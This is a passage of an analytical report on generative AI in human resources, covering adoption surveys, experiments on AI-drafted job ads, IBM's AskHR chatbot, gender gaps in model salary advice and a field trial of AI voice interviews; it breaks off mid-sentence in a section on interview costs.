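# Generative AI in Human Resources: Evidence on Efficiency, Fairness, Transparency and Accountability

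## What generative AI does in human resources, and how widely it is used

Human resources (HR) is the part of an organisation that recruits staff, settles them into their jobs (onboarding), answers their questions about leave and pay, trains them, appraises their work, advises on raises and handles dismissals. Generative AI produces new text, speech or images. In HR it is mostly a large language model (LLM), a system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes, summarises, scores or converses in response to instructions. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini are familiar products built on LLMs.

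Much of HR work is reading and writing documents, so a language model can be used in nearly all of it. The possible harm ranges from a clumsy welcome email that wastes a few minutes to a low résumé score that loses an applicant the job without anyone noticing.

### One application, from advertisement to offer

Suppose a hospital needs a payroll clerk. The payroll manager sends HR a few lines about the work, and an HR officer uses a language model to turn them into a job description and an advertisement. If the model adds a degree requirement that the manager didn't mention and the officer leaves it in, some capable people will not apply. After the advertisement is published, a chatbot on the hospital's careers page can answer questions about shifts and salary.

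Employers store and sort applications in a database called an applicant tracking system. These systems were extracting dates and job titles from résumés long before ChatGPT. A language model can also compare the whole résumé with the job description and return a summary, a score or a ranked shortlist. From this stage on, an AI output can end a person's application. If 300 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 30 files, the other 270 applicants are in practice rejected because of their ranking, even if hospital policy requires a person to make every decision.

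At the interview stage, the model may only suggest questions and schedule the interview, or it may conduct a first interview itself, by text or synthetic voice, and rate the answers. When people conduct the interview, the model can transcribe and summarize it, and a panel that works from the summary is unlikely to discuss what it leaves out. After the interviews, the model can draft the offer and rejection letters.

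The clerk who gets the job will encounter generative AI again in the onboarding plan, a chatbot that explains parental leave, training modules and the manager's draft of the annual appraisal. The employer may also use it when preparing advice about the clerk's raise or writing a dismissal letter.

### Earlier hiring models and language models

Computer scoring of applicants is older than generative AI. An earlier hiring model learned from an employer's own records. The hospital would gather the files of past applicants, turn each into a list of features (years of experience, qualifications, words on the résumé) and attach a known outcome, such as whether the hospital hired the person or how a supervisor later rated them. An algorithm then searched for the weights that best reproduced those outcomes. In the simplest version, a new applicant's score is a weighted sum:

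score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature and each w is the weight the algorithm calculated for it. If past recruiters favoured men, features correlated with being male get higher weights, which is roughly what went wrong with a recruiting model that Amazon built and abandoned.

A language model doesn't need such records because its developer has already trained it on general text and on following instructions. The recruiter supplies the job description, the résumé and an instruction, perhaps to rate the applicant from 1 to 10 and give reasons. The model then generates its reply, including the rating, piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text so far.

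This makes the tool flexible, because the recruiter can change the criteria by rewriting a sentence, while the older model needed new data and retraining. It also makes the score less stable, because different wording, or a second run with the same wording, can produce a different score. The reasons are also generated text and may not describe how the tool produced the score. Associations between names, jobs and merit in the training text can affect the score even if the hospital has never discriminated. The score is also not based on data about how payroll clerks perform at this hospital, whereas the employer could at least check the older model against an outcome, good or bad.

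A product can combine generative AI with older kinds of models. For example, it might use a language model to extract skills from a résumé and an older model to rank the applicants. A buyer can't tell from the label "AI-powered" which model does the ranking.

### Terms for judging a selection procedure

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage. If 100 women and 100 men apply for the clerk's job, and 20 women and 40 men get an interview, the selection rates are 20% and 40%. Auditors often divide the lower rate by the higher to get an impact ratio, which is 0.5 in this example.

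A gap of this kind can arise through disparate treatment or disparate impact, which American discrimination law treats separately. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as sex or race. For example, a screening tool might give the same résumé a lower score when the name changes from John to Jane. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking procedure screens out one protected group more than another without adequate justification. For example, the hospital might reject everyone with a recent career break, which would remove more women than men and reveal little about who can run a payroll.

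Validity is the degree to which a selection score measures or predicts what the job requires. A test in which applicants look for errors in a sample payroll is valid if people who do well on it later make fewer errors at work. Equal selection rates are not evidence of validity. A tool that picked names at random would select men and women at about the same rate over many vacancies, but would predict nothing. A valid test can also produce unequal rates, and the employer then has to show that the job justifies using it.

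### How many employers use AI in HR

SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% had AI in their HR function and another 7% expected to introduce it during 2026. Organisations used it most often in recruiting (27%), followed by HR technology (21%), learning and development (17%) and employee experience (14%). No more than 2% used it in inclusion and diversity. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

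SHRM asked about AI in general, so these figures are not specific to generative AI. The common uses it lists include résumé parsing and interview scheduling, which older software can also do. SHRM did not weight the answers to match the country's employers, and its report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses instead of HR staff, and its numbers look very different. Until November 2025, its Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026). Few firms would have counted a job advertisement drafted with ChatGPT as part of that. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that the revised survey covers 15 business functions, including human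 resources.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the new answers, which came from about 117,000 businesses, roughly one in ten of those approached. About 18% had used AI in at least one function during the previous two weeks, most often in sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI*, an analysis of the same survey, reports planned use in HR. Among businesses that expected to use AI in the next six months, 21.6% named human resources, ranking it eleventh of the fifteen functions. Since about 22% of all firms expected to use AI, roughly 5% of American employers expected to use it in HR.

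The 5% and 39% figures can both be right because they cover different sets of employers. Allen notes that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and a firm that small is unlikely to have an HR department or to hire often. SHRM's respondents are all HR professionals, so they work for employers large enough to have HR staff. SHRM's population is probably more relevant to a person looking for work, because firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of American firms in Allen's data but employ 56% of the workforce.

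The main regular source in Britain is the CIPD, the professional body for HR. Its *Resourcing and talent planning report 2024* (2024) draws on a survey of more than 1,000 HR professionals. The survey found that 31% of organisations used AI or machine learning in hiring, up from 16% in 2022, according to Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers*. The CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026) still describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited", with incremental growth in applicant tracking systems and online tests. AI use has risen faster among charity recruiters. CharityJob (2026), a job board for the sector, reports that the share who had ever used AI in recruitment rose from 16% to 30% in a year.

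Official European statistics also show AI use rising, but they provide little detail about HR. The share of EU businesses using AI for any purpose rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, found that 7.8% of enterprises used AI for business administrative processes in 2025, a category broad enough to include some HR work and much else.

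### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of adoption vary partly because some count any AI and others only generative AI. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked business executives about both. Allen reports its estimates that 78% of the American labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and 54% at firms that used language models. These figures differ by 24 points within one survey in one month, so a headline that replaces "AI" with "generative AI" can be badly wrong.

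Adoption estimates also depend on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts adoption at 18% when every firm counts equally and at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Some workers use AI without any decision by their employer, so the share of people who use it can differ from the share of organisations that do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026 about 55% of American workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. General Assembly, a training company, polled nearly 300 HR professionals in the United States and Britain, and 82% said they used AI in their day-to-day work, according to HRD's *Training fails to keep pace with HR’s widespread AI use*. That is about twice SHRM's figure of 39% for organisations. An HR officer who pastes a job description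 into ChatGPT would count as a user in General Assembly's poll, but the officer's employer may well not be counted in SHRM's figure.

Surveys also mix trials with routine use. In a 2026 survey by Avature, which sells recruiting software, more than half of the organisations were exploring or piloting AI, and Chain Store Age reports that only 11% had integrated it into core HR processes. The distinction matters for claims about efficiency. In a YouGov survey of more than 1,300 HR professionals and business leaders, conducted for the CIPD in January and February 2026, those whose organisations used AI ad hoc or experimentally were less likely to report better job performance than those whose organisations had built it into their workflows. Respondents assessed themselves, and organisations that were already better run may be more likely to integrate AI, so the survey cannot establish that integration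 caused the improvement.

Finally, many of the organizations that publish these figures have commercial interests. HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software, found that 61% of British HR professionals had implemented AI in hiring and 42% were using it to screen résumés, according to HR Grapevine's *HR pros back AI in hiring, but corporate guidelines are holding them* (2025). That 61% is nearly double the CIPD's 31% from the year before. Growth and differences in sampling could explain some of the gap, but a later YouGov poll makes HireVue's figure look high. Workplace Journal's *UK lagging behind in AI recruitment, YouGov finds* (2026) reports that 42% of British HR leaders were not using AI in any HR function, so at most 58% could have been using it anywhere in HR, more than a year after HireVue reported 61% using it in hiring alone. HireRight, a background-checking vendor,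 paid for the YouGov poll, so commercial sponsorship does not always raise the figure. Among the professional bodies, SHRM sells a credential in AI for HR, and a recruitment company supports the CIPD's resourcing reports.

The most defensible estimate seems to be that about a third to a half of organisations with HR staff in the United States and Britain formally use generative AI in HR. The share that routinely uses it for decisions about people must be smaller, but none of these surveys measures it.

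### Do 60% of managers use AI to decide about their staff?

A much more striking figure has circulated since the summer of 2025. Fortune's *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* (2025) reported in July that 60% of American managers were using AI for high-impact decisions about the people who report to them. In September, Okoone, a technology company, gave the same figure for "generative AI". Both accounts trace back to Resume Builder's *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*, a survey that the careers website commissioned from the online polling platform Pollfish in June 2025.

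The 60% comes from multiplying two survey results. About 65% of the 1,342 managers said they used AI at work, and 94% of those said they used it for decisions about their direct reports, which gives 61% of the whole sample. The more alarming percentages apply only to the managers who used AI for these decisions, of whom 78% used it to determine raises, 77% promotions, 66% layoffs and 64% terminations. As shares of all the managers surveyed, promotions come to about 47% and terminations to about 39%, so "half" in Resume Builder's own headline fits promotions but not firing. HR Dive correctly presented the 94% as a share of managers who already used AI.

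The change from "AI" to "generative AI" is the smaller problem. Of the managers who used AI, 53% said they relied most on ChatGPT, 29% on Copilot and 16% on Gemini, which are all built on language models.

The sample is a bigger problem. Resume Builder surveyed only full-time managers aged 25 or over with a household income of at least $75,000, an associate degree or more, and an employer with more than 11 staff. These filters exclude many supervisors in shops, restaurants and care homes, and favour office workers who tend to adopt AI early. Resume Builder mentions no weighting or response rate in its published method. A household survey cited by Allen found that about 41% of the American workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025. Managers may well be ahead of other workers, but 65% of all American managers five months earlier would be a large lead.

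It is also unclear what "determine" covers. The same managers reported using AI to create training materials (97%), build development plans (94%) and draft performance improvement plans (88%). Someone who asked ChatGPT to word a letter about a raise could truthfully have said they used AI to determine raises. A less ambiguous finding is that 5% of those who used AI to manage people let it make decisions without human input all the time, and another 16% did so often, together about 13% of the full sample. The Resume Builder survey is therefore reasonable evidence that many better-paid American office managers consult chatbots about their staff, but it cannot be used to estimate the percentage of all managers who do.

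### What HR staff do with generative AI

Surveys that ask HR staff specifically about generative AI are rare. One exploratory survey covered 150 HR professionals, 80 in the United States and 70 in Britain. It recruited only people who already used such tools at work, through the online panel Prolific, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the tools are. About 53% used generative AI for job analysis and design, 53% for training and development, and 52% for recruitment and selection. Performance management followed at 41%, and workforce planning and employee relations were near the bottom. Four in five used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot not designed for employment decisions, while only about a third used generative features inside their HR software.

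In their own words, respondents mostly described using the tools to draft inclusive job descriptions, onboarding plans, appraisal text and messages to staff. Some also used them to screen résumés or run initial interviews. One described using them to reduce large applicant pools to suitability scores and generate data to justify the ratings. The same chatbot may therefore be used to help with paperwork and to evaluate applicants on the same afternoon.

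When asked about benefits, 77% of respondents mentioned efficiency, far more than any other benefit. The problems they named were more evenly spread, with 39% mentioning difficulties of implementation, 37% privacy, ethics and legal risk, 34% inaccurate or unsuitable output, and 23% bias and fairness. The 21 respondents in the group with the heaviest use also raised many concerns. They may have learned from experience where the tools fail, or they may have more to worry about because their uses are riskier. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the link between frequency of use and type of user was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded a group of only four people.

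Employers often do not check whether AI has made HR work more efficient. In SHRM's survey, 87% of HR professionals said AI had made them more efficient, but 56% said their organisation did not formally measure the success of its AI investments.

Most academic publications on generative AI in HR are reviews, conceptual papers and research agendas that describe what the technology might do. The few empirical studies concentrate on recruitment and selection. Some find faster processes and better candidates, while others find unreliable interview ratings or personality-test scores inflated with AI help. There is very little empirical research on training, appraisal, pay and dismissal.

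## Drafting job advertisements, answering staff questions and writing appraisals

When a language model drafts a job advertisement, answers a question about leave or writes an appraisal, a person still decides what to do with the text. Employers usually justify these uses by the time or money they save. Researchers have tested that claim for job advertisements in a large randomised experiment. For staff questions, most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own chatbots, and there is hardly any evidence for appraisals.

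### Job advertisements

An employer types a sentence or two about the job, and the model returns a full advertisement with duties and required skills. In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) studied this on a large online marketplace for remote freelance work. Between 7 June and 20 July 2023, the marketplace randomly divided 181,962 newly registered employers into two groups. Employers in one group could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, for a draft when they began their first job post, while the others had to write their own.

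Employers with the option took it for about 75% of their posts, and most of them accepted the draft without edits, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. The results for the two groups were:

| Outcome | No AI draft offered | AI draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes spent writing a post | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Employers who published a post, per 1,000 | 248 | 304 |
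| Average applications per post | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Share of posts that led to a hire | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Employers who hired someone, per 1,000 | 48 | 48 |

Employers offered a draft wrote 44% faster and were more likely to post a job, but they were no more likely to hire anyone. The last row is the fairest test of matching because it counts every employer in each group, including those who declined the draft or gave up before posting. The writing times cover only employers who posted, and the offer changed who posted, which may explain part of the fall in writing time.

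One explanation for the fall in the share of posts that led to a hire is that the tool attracted employers who weren't serious about hiring. When a post takes little effort to write, employers may publish one just to see who is available. This could account for the whole fall, since 48 hires spread over 304 posts is 15.8%, almost exactly the observed rate.

Wiles and Horton argue that the drafts also made serious posts worse by replacing details that the employer would otherwise have supplied. They found that posts in the group with AI were more alike, and that employers in that group interviewed fewer applicants per post. In an example from MIT Sloan, a request for a programmer with four years' experience who knows Python and Julia becomes a search for a go-getter with a background in software engineering. If vague drafts did lead serious employers to make fewer hires, a few of the additional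 posts must have led to hires that offset the loss.

The employers' time savings came with more work for applicants. Posts in the group with AI attracted 106,565 more applications in total but led to no more jobs. That group published about 27,600 posts, so at 3.6 minutes saved per post, its employers saved roughly 1,650 hours. Even if each additional application took only one minute, applicants spent more time than that. A later version of the paper, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), puts the welfare loss per post at six times the value of the employers' time savings.

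The tool had one clear benefit for employers from countries where English is not the main language, about 1.8 more applications per post. But candidates accepted about 63% of these employers' offers with the tool, compared with 69% without it.

Unlike these employers, a hospital that needs a payroll clerk has already approved the vacancy and will advertise it with or without AI, so a surge in casual posts should not arise. The advertisement could still lose detail, however. Newer models write better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the payroll manager still has to mention that the clerk must handle night-shift supplements. An HR officer could reduce the problem by asking the manager for the essential skills before generating the advertisement, though this would take up some of the time saved.

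### Staff questions

An AI assistant for HR answers employees' questions or carries out simple transactions such as leave requests. IBM's AskHR has a long public record, but nearly all of it comes from IBM, which sells the underlying technology. According to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, a language model classifies each question, routes it to a topic such as benefits or payroll, and then generates an answer or starts one of about 80 automated tasks. IBM reports that AskHR handles 94% of common questions without passing them to a person, and that it contributed to a 40% cut in HR's operating costs over four years.

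Neither the 94% nor the 40% figure isolates the effect of generative AI. *The CHRO of IBM reveals what went wrong* (Burleigh, 2024) reported both in July 2024, when IBM's HR chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company was only then moving AskHR to generative AI. The older chatbot gave prewritten answers. Futurum Research's *IBM as Client Zero* (2026) repeated both figures. The savings figure still comes from IBM, which commissioned the Futurum study and supplied materials and interviews for it, although Futurum says it kept full editorial control.

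The baseline for IBM's figures is hard to establish. IBM launched AskHR in 2017 and hardly anyone used it. LaMoreaux recounts in IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise* that in 2018 the company shut the HR phone line and email address and withdrew dedicated HR support from 21,000 first-line managers. IBM's reported 75% fall in support tickets since 2016 includes that period, so it may partly reflect the loss of other ways to ask. IBM publishes no starting budget for the 40% cut. LaMoreaux also mentions a consistently shrinking HR budget and the merger of more than 25 types of leave into one. Simpler leave rules reduce the number of questions, whether a person or a chatbot answers them.

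Employee satisfaction initially fell to −35 after the change, on a scale from −100 to +100, then rose to +74, according to IBM's *AskHR*. IBM attributes the recovery to faster transactions, quicker access to human experts and, later, generative AI. It calls the measure a customer satisfaction score in *AskHR* and a net promoter score in LaMoreaux's account, although the two are normally based on different survey questions.

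The 94% also does not measure how many answers were right. An employee who believed a wrong answer, or gave up, could count as contained. The number of requests that reached a person depends on whether the 94% refers to conversations or interactions. IBM reports more than 2.1 million conversations a year and, in the same account, 11.5 million interactions in 2024. If 6% went to a person, that is about 126,000 requests on the first count and 690,000 on the second. For 2025, IBM counts 16 million individual messages. Futurum Research describes these as inquiries, but one inquiry can easily take several messages.

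People still handle complex and sensitive cases, including low performance and misconduct. They also supervise the chatbot, and their time is part of its cost. Fore (2026), in *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*, reports that HR staff at IBM will spend more time intervening with chatbots and less answering every question themselves. PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles* describes junior HR staff correcting the output when a chatbot falls short.

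An invented answer about leave can cost far more than the conversation saved. Suppose an AI assistant tells an employee who earns $1,500 a week that she has 16 weeks of fully paid parental leave, when the policy gives 12. Either the employer pays an unplanned $6,000, or she loses that money after planning around the answer. If each correct answer saves HR $6 of staff time, the $6,000 loss equals the savings from 1,000 correct answers.

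A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer $650.88 because its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, according to MLT Aikins' *That wasn't me, that was my chatbot*. The case is only a rough guide to an employee's claim over leave or pay, which would also involve employment law and the contract.

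Language models can also get the arithmetic wrong when staff ask about pay. *Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems* (Maclean, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could calculate net pay for sets of 100 invented employees. On simple pay, four models were right for 99% to 100% of employees. On complex pay, with capped taxes and deductions for debts, and given only a minimal instruction, GPT 5 and Perplexity Pro were within five cents of the right answer for 85% of employees, Claude Sonnet 4 for 22% and Grok for 12%.

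Explicit formulas raised three of those models to 99% or 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to zero. The main results exclude a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its output often broke the required format. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. Even so, an employer has little reason to let a chatbot calculate net pay when payroll software can do it and the chatbot can explain the result.

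### Appraisals and pay advice

To write an appraisal, a manager types notes about the employee's year and the model returns several polished paragraphs. The model may invent an achievement, or soften a specific complaint until the employee can't tell what to change. It may also describe the same performance differently for a man and a woman. Few studies appear to have tested directly for this gender difference, so the evidence has to come from related tasks.

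*It's How You Ask* (2026) examines whether models respond differently to users whose wording is more typical of women or of men, and its prompts include a request for help with an email arranging a mid-year appraisal. Wording influenced the models more than explicit markers such as names. This finding concerns the writer's style, not the sex of the employee under review, but it suggests that two managers with the same opinion of an employee could receive different drafts, and that deleting the employee's name from the notes would not prevent this difference.

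The evidence on pay is much stronger. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 queries to language models on behalf of invented job candidates who were about to negotiate. The first 6,000 queries stated the candidate's sex and varied age and occupation in the same way for men and women. On average, the models advised male candidates to ask for $2,408 more than female candidates.

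The main study used the other 80,000 queries to test preregistered hypotheses. The researchers varied only first names and pronouns to signal sex, and kept qualifications, experience and job the same. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594) and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915), with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The pooled average gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues put little weight on it because the models differed so much.

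The models also ranked 25 employment terms by how hard the candidate should press for them. They gave remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher priority for women, and stock options, relocation help and severance pay higher priority for men. For remote work, the odds of a higher ranking were 2.3 times as high for women. The researchers asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with a breadwinner and which with a caregiver. The gender differences in the models' rankings closely matched those associations, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in absolute value.

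The models may have been predicting real average preferences, since women may value flexibility more on average. Born and colleagues reply that the candidates had revealed nothing about their families or wishes, so the advice applied a group average to an individual. Preferences also explain the salary figures less well. A woman who wants flexible hours may accept lower pay in return, but there was no indication in the queries that this candidate wanted them.

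The study tested advice to candidates, and the gap might differ when an employer asks what to offer or how large a raise to give. It also used English prompts, American jobs and stereotypically White names, and did not test whether people follow the advice. But some managers already use the same kinds of models when deciding raises. An employer can check its own prompt by running it many times with only the name and pronouns changed. A single pair of answers would not be enough, because the output varies between runs. The employer can also compare the raises it gives to men and women, whereas a candidate can't see what the model would have advised someone else.

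### What an efficiency claim has to count

The minutes a model saves on a draft are only the first line of the account. A fuller calculation is:

net saving = time saved in writing − checking time − cost of errors − licence cost

The employer should convert everything into the same unit, either hours or money, and measure the quality of the final result separately. For an advertisement, the measure is whether it led to a suitable hire. For an HR assistant, staff can check a random sample of answers against the policy. For an appraisal, the employee and manager can say whether the text is accurate and specific, and HR can compare the wording used for men and women.

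The calculation also has to include the time of people outside HR. If a company closes its HR phone line and managers spend longer finding answers, HR's budget falls but the company may save nothing. IBM says its managers complete HR transactions 75% faster than before, which would be a gain, but it has not published a full account of their time.

Time savings across a whole job are usually smaller than savings on the tasks that suit AI best. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to employment records. They found average time savings of 3% and no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Humlum told Fortune in May 2025 that AI can help HR professionals write job posts faster, but that it matters what people do with the time they save.

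The following example is illustrative, with invented figures. A hospital's managers write 120 appraisals a year, and their time costs $50 an hour.

| Item | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing by hand, 60 minutes each | 120 |
| Writing with the model, 20 minutes each | 40 |
| **Apparent saving** | **80** |
| Checking each draft against the year's records, 25 minutes each | −50 |
| Correcting six errors that employees find, two hours each | −12 |
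| Licence cost of $400, converted to hours | −8 |
| **Net saving** | **10** |

Checking alone uses up 50 of the 80 hours saved on writing. A hospital that timed only the writing would report a 67% saving, but the actual saving is about 8%.

If managers skim each draft in five minutes, checking takes only 10 hours and the net saving appears to rise to 50 hours. But if skimming lets 20 more errors through, correcting them takes another 40 hours, and the saving falls back to 10.

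## Job interviews conducted by AI

First interviews take recruiters a lot of time, so employers with thousands of applicants have a reason to automate them. Applicants have more to lose in an interview than when reading a vague job advertisement, because a misheard answer or a dropped call can end their application. Three recent field studies have tested automated interviews with real job applicants. In the largest, AI interviews led to more offers and hires but did not make hiring faster.

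### How a voice interviewer works

An AI voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation, usually by telephone. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, describe three systems that work in a loop:

1. Speech recognition turns the applicant's answer into text. It breaks the sound into phonetic units and then works out the most likely words, with a language model helping when the line is noisy or the speech unclear.
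2. A language model takes this text and generates the next question or a follow-up, in the order that the employer's interview guide sets.
3. Speech synthesis turns the question into sound. It works out the pronunciation, sets the stress, intonation and pace, and generates a voice.

If an applicant for a hospital payroll job says she ran payroll for 200 hotel employees, the AI interviewer can ask which software she used before moving on to shift patterns. After the interview, a recruiter receives the recording and a transcript. If speech recognition turns "200" into "two", the mistake goes into the transcript, and a recruiter who reads it without listening to the recording will judge her by the wrong number.

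The three systems also have to be quick, because each adds a delay and long pauses make a conversation awkward. The agent has to cope with accents and background noise, keep to the subject and avoid inventing facts about the job.

### A trial with 70,884 applications

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, ran a trial with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that belongs to the outsourcing group Teleperformance. The company was hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies, in jobs that paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025 it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. A computer randomly assigned 40,103 of these to a voice agent called Anna AI and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and the other 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. Jabarian and Henkel registered the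 trial the day before it began and uploaded a corrected analysis plan on 25 March, while it was running.

Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, with up to 14 topics such as commuting, shifts, work history and career goals. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer. This recruiter had conducted the interview in the human group but had not spoken to the applicant in the AI group.

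| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later. All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. But in a survey after the trial, 48% of the company's recruiters predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, while only 13% predicted they would raise it.

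Among candidates who started work, those who had the AI interview were no more likely to still be employed after a month. The share was 82% in both groups (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that AI-interviewed candidates who started work were 6% more likely to stay 30 days, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. The AI interviews therefore produced more hires, who stayed about as long as the others.

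A month in the job is also little evidence of how well someone does it. The revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, notes that only some of the hires had performance records and that the three measures covered different sets of workers and months. The productivity finding is therefore weaker evidence than the results for job offers and starts, which count every applicant the computer assigned to the two groups.

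All of this evidence comes from one recruitment company and one type of job. Customer-service staff spend their days talking to strangers in English, so a telephone interview is close to a sample of their work. It would reveal less about whether someone can run a payroll. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian says voice AI in its current form probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

On 1 August 2025, after the study had ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post as PSG's Chief AI Economist and a renewed five-year research partnership. The paper discloses both and states that the company had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. Random assignment and a registered plan leave little room to influence the main results, but there is more room to influence the explanation of those results, which depends on choices about how to analyse the transcripts.

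### Why more applicants received offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to what they call controlled variance. Human recruiters differ from one another, and the same recruiter may ask about career goals in the morning and skip them in the afternoon. The AI follows the interview guide more consistently but still adapts its follow-up questions, so differences between two transcripts are more likely to reflect the applicants than the interviewers.

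The transcripts give this account some support. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five in the median human interview. AI interviews also had more exchanges between interviewer and applicant, and applicants asked fewer questions and gave fewer short acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". In the human group, applicants whose interviews had more exchanges were more likely to get an offer, while those who asked more questions or gave more acknowledgements were less likely to get one.

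These correlations have other possible explanations, however. In the human group, the number of topics no longer predicted offers once Jabarian and Henkel controlled for test scores and other characteristics, although a comprehensive interview still did. The number of topics also depends on when the interviewer stops. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living near enough, while the AI did so in about 7%. A recruiter who stops after two questions may already know enough to reject the applicant. An applicant who asks fewer questions may also learn less about the job.

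Recruiters may also have been more lenient when they reviewed AI interviews. They gave these an average score of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for the interviews they had conducted themselves, even though applicants in the AI group did slightly worse on the language test. But leniency alone should have made the additional hires weaker. Instead, 68% of offers in the AI group led to someone starting work, compared with 65% in the human group, and new starters in both groups were equally likely to stay for a month. This counts against leniency as the whole explanation, although a month is a short time in which to judge new hires.

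Recruiters also relied less on the interview score and more on the language test when the AI had conducted the interview. Some of the gain may therefore have come from giving more weight to the test, which a company could do without AI.

### What applicants chose and how they felt

Of the applicants who were given a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among people applying remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment site. Convenience is one likely reason, because applicants could do the AI interview at any hour, including straight after the invitation.

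The way the company offered the choice may also have influenced what applicants chose. If remote applicants did not respond to the invitation in time, the AI agent called them, explained how it worked and asked whether they wanted an AI or a human interviewer. They were already talking to the AI and could continue with it. The 78% therefore does not measure how many people would prefer an AI if a human recruiter were available at the same moment.

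Applicants who chose the human recruiter had better test scores, averaging 3.37 out of 6 in English compared with 3.14 for those who chose the AI, so a company that lets applicants choose can't judge the two kinds of interview by comparing the people who took them.

In 5% of AI interviews the applicant was unwilling to continue with the AI, and in another 7% the system failed. The results for job offers and starts include these applicants, and the AI group still did better.

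In a survey after the interview, applicants in the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the company, though the AI group found the interview less natural. In the AI group, 3.30% (62 people) said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% (22 people) in the human group. The difference is statistically significant, but the counts are small and only 14% of the people invited completed the survey.

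The survey question also measures how applicants felt they were treated. An applicant can't know whether the interviewer would have treated someone of another gender differently, and their answer would not reflect a biased decision made later from the transcript. The survey therefore suggests that applicants felt slightly better treated, but it is not evidence that men and women had more equal chances of an offer.

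### Time from application to first day

Automated interviews can start sooner, but that shortens the whole process only if the later stages keep up. Jabarian and Henkel measured the time between stages for remote applicants who went on to start work:

| Median number of days | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Application to interview | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Interview to offer | 2.58 | 6.69 |
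| Offer to first day | 12 | 12 |
| **Whole process** | **19** | **22** |

(The stages do not add up to the total because each figure is a separate median.)

In the 2025 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper, the AI saved less than five hours before the interview, but the company then took four days longer to decide. They attribute the delay to recruiters needing more time to review interviews they did not conduct. The three-day difference in the whole process could be due to chance (p = 0.062), but there is no sign that the AI made hiring faster.

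An application can sit in a queue for six days and then take a recruiter ten minutes to review, so a long wait does not necessarily mean a lot of work. If the AI frees recruiters from interviewing, the company could shorten the queue by moving some of them to reviewing. Until it does, good applicants have more time to accept another offer, and many people in this market apply to several recruitment companies at once.

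### When an AI interview saves money

To estimate when an AI interviewer pays for itself, Jabarian and Henkel divide the set-up cost by the saving on each interview:

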